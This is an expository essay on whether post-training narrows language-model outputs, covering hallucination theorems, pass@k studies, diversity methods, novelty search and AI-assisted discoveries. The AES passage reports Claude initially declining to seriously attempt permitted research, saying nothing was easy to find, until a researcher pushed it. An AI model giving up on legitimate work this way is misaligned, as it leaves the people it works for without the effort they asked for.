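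A generator can also have a high overall density and still leave large gaps. Suppose it covers the positive whole numbers except for a run of k + 1 numbers starting at 2^k, for every k. It misses fewer than 250 of the first million numbers, and its density is 1, but the gaps keep getting longer. If nearby numbers represented similar texts, a long gap could leave out a whole topic or style.

Kleinberg and Wei's *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures coverage within every large region. For some countable families, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Their *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) then works out the best possible local coverage. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best value for every candidate at once, though that value can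 be anything from zero to one-half. In two or more dimensions, as with embeddings, achieving the best coverage of one candidate can mean covering another less well, in which case a developer would have to decide which possible truths to favour.

### Allowing some false outputs forever

All these generators must eventually stop making errors, which real models have not done. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let errors continue forever as long as their long-run share of outputs stays within a limit. For every limit above zero, such as 10% or 20%, they found a family that a generator can handle at that error rate but not at any lower one.

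Allowing a generator to make more errors does not always let it cover more of the true outputs. In one family, a generator can learn to avoid errors completely, but its outputs may cover a vanishing share of the true set, and no amount of hallucination can guarantee a larger share. Panigrahi and colleagues also found that, for any error rate above zero and any coverage up to one-half, some family has exactly those values as the lowest error rate and the highest coverage a generator can guarantee.

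These families are all uncountable, meaning that their sets cannot all be put in a numbered list. Every countable family allows a coverage of one-half with finitely many errors, so continued hallucination brings no gain there by these measures. Any family of sets that computer programs or grammars can describe is countable, so the results have little bearing on the families that people would normally use to model language.

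Allowing errors does help with countable families if the generator has to meet deadlines. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) gave credit for a string only if it appeared by a certain step, with earlier deadlines for more important strings. They found a family in which every generator that eventually stops making errors can end up with a timely coverage of zero, however generous the deadlines. A generator that avoids errors stays inside a much smaller set while the examples fit it, and so misses the deadlines for everything else.

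A generator that keeps making errors, but at a rate that falls towards zero, can achieve a timely coverage of one-half. The deadlines must grow faster than linearly with a string's position in the order. If the tenth string is due by step 100 and the hundredth by step 10,000, the error rate after t steps must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. A rate of 1/√t is on the order of 1,000 errors in a million outputs. In this setting, requiring perfect accuracy does cause collapse, and allowing a small, shrinking error rate prevents it.

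### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, took a different, probabilistic approach. They call a model calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. They considered arbitrary facts that no general rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

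If a fifth of the facts in the training documents appear only once, a standard statistical estimate is that about a fifth of the facts in new documents will be absent from the training data. About a fifth of a calibrated model's outputs must therefore be statements that were not in its training data. But the model has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

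Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower limit that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of similar falsehoods. If n is one million, M is 20%, H is a million times F and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit is 20% − 0 − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

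For facts of this kind, the rival claim is almost exactly right. Of 1,000 outputs from the model in the example, about 200 would be statements absent from the training data, and almost certainly all of them would be false. If the model stopped making them, its outputs would be less varied, but it would lose only errors.

The argument does not apply to facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known papers, or to facts that follow from rules, such as sums. It also does not apply to most new ideas, because evidence and reasoning usually make some unseen ideas more plausible than others.

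*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why pretraining leads to calibration. Suppose we multiply the probability of every answer that a model gives more than a certain probability by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If these confident answers have 90% of the model's probability but make up only 80% of the data, the slope of the loss (in natural logarithms) at s = 1 is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. Training can keep improving the model this way until the two percentages match.

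A model that makes no errors on hard facts must therefore be badly calibrated, and the paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training moves models partway toward this. On a multiple-choice test, the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning worsened its calibration. Kalai and Vempala describe this as the trade-off for fewer hallucinations.

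Post-training can also encourage guessing, depending on how it scores answers. If a correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses half a point, the same guess averages −0.35 points, so "I don't know" scores higher.

### How much applies to real models

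The yes-or-no definitions of consistency and breadth fit real language models poorly because, as Kalai and Vempala note, these models commonly give every string some probability above zero. Such a model has perfect breadth and no consistency, even if it produces a falsehood only once in a trillion outputs. Users care how often falsehoods and unusual valid outputs appear, and only the results about rates address how often falsehoods do.

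A guarantee in the limit may also take longer to apply than any real training run. Suppose there are only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a generator can eventually identify the true set by guessing the even-length set until it sees an odd-length string. But no fixed number of examples is always enough, because the adversary can withhold odd-length strings for arbitrarily long. The impossibility theorems, in turn, show only that no generator can succeed on every set in a family, which leaves open whether a model can do well on the one set that matters to its users.

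The theorem in *On the Limits of Language Generation* holds even when examples are drawn at random instead of ordered by an adversary, which makes the worst case less artificial. The result still depends on the family of candidates. Nobody has shown whether the true statements or good stories that people might write are more like the multiples, where examples eventually identify the right candidate, or the integers, where they may not.

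The theorems also treat all valid strings as equally good. A generator could cover half of a true set with endless rewordings of familiar claims and still miss every new idea. Local density addresses part of this problem, but only if the embedding separates ideas and not just topics or styles.

The trade-off in these theorems comes from uncertainty about which outputs are valid. That may explain why a careful model avoids obscure facts, but not why so many models compare time to a river. Thousands of other comparisons would be just as valid, and using one would not risk stating a falsehood.

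## Whether unusual outputs are lost or only rarer

A model that keeps comparing time to a river might be unable to produce any other comparison, or it might produce one on the fiftieth attempt or when asked to avoid rivers. According to premise 3, narrower outputs mean less exploration. How much less depends on whether the model can still produce other outputs, and how easily.

An unusual output is *rare* if repeating the ordinary prompt a realistic number of times would produce it. It is *available on request* if the ordinary prompt almost never produces it but a more specific one does. It is *lost* if it is too improbable to find either way, even if it is still possible.

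Sampling the same prompt many times detects rare outputs, and changing the prompt detects outputs the model produces only when asked differently. Verbalized sampling, for example, works because a model that always tells the same coffee joke can still list others. If neither test finds an output, the model can be briefly retrained on a few examples. If the output then returns, the model probably still had most of what it needed to produce it.

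### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Suppose training then turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets, and the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts.

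A single-attempt score (pass@1) can't show whether a model has lost unusual outputs or only produces them less often. A model that solved every problem 60% of the time would have a pass@1 of 60%, but it would reach 99% within five attempts because it could still solve every problem.

Repeated failure is also weaker evidence that a solution is lost than it seems. If 256 attempts at a problem all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

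### Base models against reinforcement-trained models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this crossing in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained this way.

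The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As one model trained, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

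Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on 23% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 of these problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to five of the six clear cases on the AIME. The crossing also appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass all the tests.

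They conclude that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not add new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found much the same on easier problems. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but got right afterwards. Without the training, the model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The solutions that seemed absent under greedy decoding were therefore not very rare.

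The crossing is common but doesn't always happen. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Average pass@256 on three sets of problems barely changed, from 70.8% to 71.4%, but on Minerva it fell from 57.2% to 47.7%.

### Whether rewards can add solutions

In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage:

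Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a small constant. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With eight attempts and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each, all eight fail 99.2% of the time.

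The filtered model keeps only right answers, so if only one answer in a million is right, it gives that answer every time. The difficulty is finding that answer during training, not the objective itself.

Longer training might make solutions common that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a solution needs three steps, each of which the base model takes 1% of the time, so the whole solution has a probability of one in a million. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises its probability to 50%, the whole solution has a probability of one in eight. The model has then gained an ability for practical purposes, even though the solution's probability was never zero.

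According to Cai and colleagues, some researchers have found that longer, carefully controlled training extends what models can solve. Any such claim needs evidence from many attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, training for another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, but accuracy can rise without a model becoming able to solve any new problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether trained models could eventually overtake the base model with more training, and the models they tested are small by current standards.

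Cai and colleagues instead gave the models some of the solutions they were missing. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit and continued training it with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

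This shows that a model's limit can move, but not that rewards alone can move it. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every number of attempts. Still, about 60 worked examples can't contain the solutions to all the test problems. The model more likely learned general approaches from them, or began using its existing approaches often enough for the rewards to reinforce them.

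### Different solutions to the same problem

Pass@k doesn't count different solutions. ModeBench, a test from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, uses problems with several solutions, such as colouring a network so that linked points differ. A program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it is. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers differ:

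D = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. If a model uses six colourings equally often, D is 0.83. If it uses one 95% of the time and the other five 1% each, D is 0.10, although it has lost none of them.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and D fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the method.

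In another test, of how far repeated sampling could recover the alternatives, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 32 problems per category and difficulty level 512 times. The number of distinct solutions soon levelled off. The programming problems had several hundred known solutions on average, and 512 attempts found between one and four. Each missing solution probably had a chance below about 0.6% per attempt, so most of them are lost to someone who only repeats the question.

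It is unclear whether training removed unusual outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol, because no base version was available for comparison. The model might easily find another colouring if the prompt ruled out the usual one. Combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either model gave alone, because different models tend to produce different ones.

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a remedy that helps identify the cause. Their method, replay, stores one example of each correct solution the model finds during training and keeps training on all of them equally. MARA can only reward a good answer that the model still produces, but replay keeps training the model on a solution after it has stopped producing it. With replay, models of three sizes solved more problems and kept more ways of solving them.

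The model itself had generated all the stored solutions, and the reward for a correct answer didn't change. The model could have kept these solutions without becoming less accurate, but ordinary training had stopped reinforcing them. This supports the explanation by Sinha and colleagues, in which a common answer becomes even more likely because it appears more often in training. It also shows how a rare solution becomes lost, since training reinforces it less as it appears less often.

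### What perplexity under the base model reveals

Researchers can measure how well a base model predicts a trained model's solution, without waiting for the base model to produce that solution itself. Yue and colleagues did this for two AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the more predictable of the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model could already produce such reasoning.

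Lee and colleagues used the same test to look for unfamiliar reasoning. Their training method, SAGE, changes the reference model in the KL penalty to favour less explored answers. The most successful version favours answers that pass through points where the model's next step is uncertain. They collected 64 answers from every model to each of two geometry problems and measured the answers' perplexity under the base model. The SAGE models produced more answers with very high perplexity than ordinary GRPO did. Lee and colleagues interpret this as access to rarer lines of reasoning.

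That inference is weak because perplexity averages over every token. Suppose the base model gives a probability of one in a million to one brilliant step in a 1,000-token solution. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%. But a less familiar style that lowers the average probability per token from 0.5 to 0.4 raises perplexity by 25% without any new idea. Lee and colleagues themselves observe that surprising tokens mostly reflect rare wording or unusual numbers.

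High perplexity can also come from mistakes, and the SAGE paper does not report limiting the test to correct answers. Even the version of SAGE that adjusts the reference model at random produced more high-perplexity answers than GRPO.

Low perplexity doesn't settle the question either. A 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, so the base model will practically never produce that exact text. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the texts that use the same reasoning, which can't be calculated from the perplexity of one text.

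Counting methods directly is more useful. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the base model's correct AIME solutions, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after the best version of SAGE. The count is rough because the researchers identified the method by searching for phrases such as "assume for contradiction". The increase suggests that SAGE made a rare method more common rather than creating a new one.

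### What a higher temperature can restore

Raising the sampling temperature makes rare outputs more frequent without retraining. If training raised all the original probabilities to the same power and rescaled them, a temperature equal to that power restores them exactly. In the typicality example from Zhang and colleagues, training cubed the probabilities and turned a ratio of 9 to 1 into 729 to 1. A temperature of 3, applied to the probabilities of whole answers, would restore the original ratio.

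But raising the temperature never changes the order of the probabilities, so it can't make a good rare answer more likely than a bad one that started ahead of it. It also increases the share of nonsense. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 98% of the time, a good alternative 1%, and each of 100 nonsensical answers 0.01%. At a temperature of 2, the alternative rises to 4.8%, but nonsense rises from 1% to 48%. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model during training for spreading out its probabilities, also doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

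Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explained their results. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This raised the trained model's pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's, so training had done more than sharpen the probabilities evenly.

However, their standard settings, a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 95%, may have hidden some solutions. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, that temperature changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. Nucleus sampling, which software usually applies afterwards, discards the less likely token. A solution that depends on that token would seem lost even though the model gives the token a 10% chance.

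On ModeBench, higher temperatures also uncovered more solutions, but sometimes reduced accuracy. This is consistent with some solutions being only rare, and others being so improbable and mixed with so many errors that raising the temperature can't recover them efficiently.

### When a model stops following the request

A narrow default may do little harm if users can still get other outputs by asking. For example, a cooking assistant can suggest meat by default as long as it switches when the user says they are vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use "default collapse" for the narrowing of ordinary answers and "steerability" for the ability to adopt a different view when told to. They tested whether training that causes default collapse also damages steerability.

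The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. At intervals, they asked the models new questions, first with no guidance and then with an instruction to follow one side's principle. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed each side's principle when told to.

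The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question when given no guidance. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when told to follow the other side. This happened whether they were trained on example answers or on preferences, and it extended to topics left out of the training. When the models answered in their own words, they could be steered for longer. Some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing it from two options.

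Steering may have failed because a model would not follow the instruction, or because it no longer knew which answer the instruction called for. To find out, the researchers described a view and asked which answer expressed it. Models usually failed this test on the same questions where steering failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

The researchers then trained the final Llama models briefly on recognition questions for both sides. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Before this retraining, the other view was lost by the definitions above, since a direct request no longer produced it. But it returned so quickly that the models had probably kept most of the underlying knowledge. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording,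 so the retraining may partly have taught the models to handle that kind of prompt.

The experiment shows that developers can fix a model's inability to produce other outputs without changing its narrow default, so the two are separate problems. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment doesn't show how steerable commercial models are.

### Three methods for restoring variety

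If a method restores variety using only what the model already has, its success is also evidence that unusual outputs had become rarer rather than lost. If the method supplies new material, the variety may have come from that material instead.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method for training a model to give more varied answers. The study trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer each prompt in six numbered roles, using plain instructions such as "You are role 3". An answer earned a diversity reward for differing from the other five, but only if a separate model scored it above a quality threshold. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different ones, compared with 18 before training.

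| Measure | Without reasoning: before | After MoDA | With reasoning: before | After MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.136 | 0.909 |
| Average accuracy on seven general tests | 62.9% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 84.5% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 83.9% |
| Quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |

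Without reasoning, variety and quality rose together, which counts against the idea that the missing variety was mostly errors. But two multiple-choice tests with low starting scores account for more than 80% of the gain in average accuracy. The accuracy tests also didn't use roles, so they don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

The result with reasoning looks worse. The quality score fell, and the distance of 0.909 suggests that some answers had drifted off the subject. Jiang and colleagues found about the same distance between randomly paired answers, most of which responded to different requests, although the two studies used different embeddings.

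The examples also show that a model can score well on a measure of diversity even if its outputs aren't very imaginative. When asked for a book that often appears on lists of the best books, the original model always named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. MoDA's six roles named five other books between them, but four of those books had "night" or "midnight" in the title. One was *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel that is an odd choice for such a list.

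The original model could already produce part of the variety when given the same role prompts. MoDA's embedding diversity was 77% higher than prompting achieved, and a version trained only for quality was less varied than prompting alone, so the diversity reward contributed to MoDA's gain.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested the opposite approach, supplying human examples with the desired variety. It measured how often two answers to the same question match and divided the model's rate by the human rate. If people split evenly between two answers, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model gives those answers 90% and 10% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.64.

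Three of the four small models in the study started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions. Fine-tuning on enough human responses brought all four close to 1. For computer programs, the ratios were based on average similarity rather than exact agreement. They started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. The study also proves that the gap between the two rates of agreement can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model.

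Both results are further evidence against the idea that matching the data causes collapse. They are weaker evidence on whether the missing answers were lost or only rarer, because the human examples supplied those answers again. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee good answers, or even the right ones. A model would score 1 if it gave two answers 10% and 90% of the time when people gave them 90% and 10% of the time.

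In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's weights (its internal numbers) without supplying any examples. They gave the model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and identified the weights that mattered more for the creative prompts. Then they multiplied those weights by a constant slightly different from one.

The researchers tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the test that asks for words as unrelated as possible. Scores rose by up to 14 percentile points on a human scale. The share of answers taken up by each model's ten most common words fell from 25.5% to 15.3%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because they chose the best settings for each model on the same test.

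The method also worked on tasks that were not used to choose its settings. In a study with 720 people, raters found the altered models' suggested uses for everyday objects more original and surprising, but less useful. The average similarity between suggestions from the same model fell by only 2.4%.

Since the models received no new text, they must already have been able to produce the less common words. But getting the models to produce them lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.1 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving unchanged the weights that mattered most for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that a model's creative and factual abilities share weights, though their way of identifying important weights may be too crude to separate the two.

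## Whether less varied outputs prevent discovery

According to premise 4, valuable new ideas lie among improbable outputs, so people who use a narrower model find fewer such ideas. Some of the best evidence for this comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies, alters and selects candidate solutions. In some experiments, searches that rewarded only difference reached a goal that searches rewarding progress towards it failed to reach.

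### When aiming for the goal leads to a dead end

Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* with a simulated robot in a maze. According to *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which reused the test, the robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns the readings into movements. The search runs the robot with each network, then makes altered copies of the networks that score best.

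The obvious score, how close the robot gets to the goal, is misleading because the mazes contain dead ends. Suppose one dead end stops 2 metres from the goal, behind a wall, and the only open route first leads 15 metres away. The search discards a robot that has learned only the first part of the open route, because it finishes further from the goal than one stuck in the dead end. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), searches scored this way often settle in a dead end. Lehman and Stanley call such a goal deceptive, because it leads the search the wrong way.

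Novelty search ignores the goal. It records where earlier robots finished and scores each new robot by its average distance from the k nearest of those places:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the new robot finished and the μᵢ are the k nearest recorded places. The first robot to reach the dead end scores well, but the hundredth scores almost nothing. A robot that gets slightly further along the open route now scores well, even though it is moving away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search significantly outperformed goal-based search, both in the maze and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

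*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, by the same researchers, argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because a distant goal gives less information about which small steps lead to it. Someone who wanted faster mail in 1780 would have had no reason to pay for experiments on frogs' legs, yet those experiments led to the battery, which led to the telegraph.

Reward training could cause the same problem in a language model if it removes low-scoring answers that would have led to useful ones. But novelty search compares what the robots do rather than picking improbable outputs at random, so a thousand different networks that drive their robots into the same wall count as one behaviour. The maze is also closed, so the search eventually runs out of places to explore other than the goal. In an open field, a robot could keep scoring well by driving further and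 further away.

### What it costs to find a rarer idea

Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish. A program that types 20 random letters has about one chance in 2 × 10²⁸ of producing "germscauseinfections", the same chance as for any other 20-letter string. The improbability of a text therefore doesn't show that it is valuable. Discovery needs both variation and some way to select the good results.

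If a reliable checker does the selecting, we can calculate what narrowing costs. Suppose an idea has probability p on each independent try. The number of tries that gives a 95% chance of finding it is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An idea with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per try needs about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If narrowing the model's outputs makes the idea 100 times rarer, it needs about 30 million. At one cent per try, the cost rises from $3,000 to $300,000, a serious expense but one a large laboratory could afford. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the search would cost more money than exists, so the idea would be effectively lost.

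Narrowing does more harm when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker approves every good idea but also one bad idea in 1,000. In 300,000 tries with the broader model, it approves about three good ideas and 300 bad ones. In 30 million tries with the narrower model, it approves about three good ideas and 30,000 bad ones. If an expert needs an hour to examine each, the work grows from about two months to about 15 years. With no checker, more tries only add more unsorted ideas.

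The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which they may not be if everyone uses the same model. Suppose any one model has a 30% chance of being able to find a particular idea. The chance that at least one of five models can find it is 83% if their blind spots are unrelated, but still 30% if all five are copies of the same model.

However, a search can take far fewer tries if the checker's score reflects partial progress. In the earlier example of a three-step solution with a 1% chance per step, finding all three steps at once takes about a million tries on average. If each step improves the score by itself, a search that keeps every improvement takes about 300.

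AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches in this way. Language models propose changes to a computer program, the system runs and scores each version, and the better versions go into later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaEvolve is also designed to keep a varied collection of programs, which helps it avoid the dead ends that trapped the maze robots. Because some of its variety comes from the search procedure, it depends less on the variety of the model's default answers.

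### Research ideas that looked better than they were

Research ideas are much harder to check than programs. In 2024, Si and colleagues ran a large blind comparison of ideas from a language model and from human experts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes their system, which generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Many of the generated ideas were duplicates, but reviewers still judged the selected ones more novel than the experts' ideas.

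In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random, and reviewers scored the results. The table shows how scores changed from the written idea to the finished project.

| Score | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

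Before anyone carried them out, the model's ideas scored higher on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though this difference was not statistically significant. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* attributes the change partly to the reviewers' task. Reviewers of a written idea often speculate about whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the experiments.

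Duplication left fewer ideas to choose from, but the system still produced many that seemed new to experts. It was worse at identifying which ideas would work than at producing new ones, and a model with more improbable outputs would have had the same problem with more ideas to sort through. The models in these studies are old by current standards.

Using another language model to make the selection could also narrow the results, by discarding unusual ideas that the system had already found. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that paper reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and put less weight on novelty than expert reviews do.

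### Two attacks on ciphers

Cryptography has a better test, because running an attack shows whether it recovers the secret key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's language models. The first was on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the new attack effectively halves its key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

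Several copies of Mythos worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. They reviewed the literature, reasoned about possible attacks and ran experiments, then wrote a program to test the result from start to finish. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. He or she mainly gave general advice, such as suggesting ways to keep track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

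Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK could be attacked if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure, but not whether anyone could do so. Two copies of Mythos investigated the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other worked out how to exploit it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. If both had reasoned in the same way, they might have missed the attack, but two copies of a single model varied enough to find it.

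The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. At first, Claude made no serious attempt, writing that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need prompting, and Claude rewrote its set-up to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, it received three substantive prompts, which told it to keep the same target and look for something worth publishing.

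Claude then found what it called the Möbius Bridge. The best earlier attack had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in an enormous table. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attack no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute. Even so, with some further improvements, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

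Claude's initial refusal fits premise 3 well, because the standard opinion about AES kept the model from exploring. But a request of a few sentences, which required no knowledge of cryptography, was enough to get it to explore.

Selecting correct results took longer than generating them. Researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, too many for anyone to run. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography.

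Both attacks are evidence against the claim that a post-trained model can't discover anything important. They don't show that narrowing a model's outputs doesn't hinder discovery, because Anthropic did not compare Mythos with a more varied version of the same model, which might have found the attacks sooner or found others.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day using several proof-checkers.

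*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on who did what. Alpöge says he planned to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

In one example Alpöge gives, an older proof of a related theorem uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. It proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

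So the model produced an idea that an expert found very surprising, and the idea worked. Nobody has published how probable the idea was under the model, so we can't say whether Claude found it by luck after many attempts or whether it followed naturally from Alpöge's plan, in which case it was new but not improbable.

The model underestimated what it could do. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that this level of effort would produce a proof within 40 days, and said any figure above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

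Mathematicians don't yet know how original the proof is. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to win at chess. Torres (2026) mentions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

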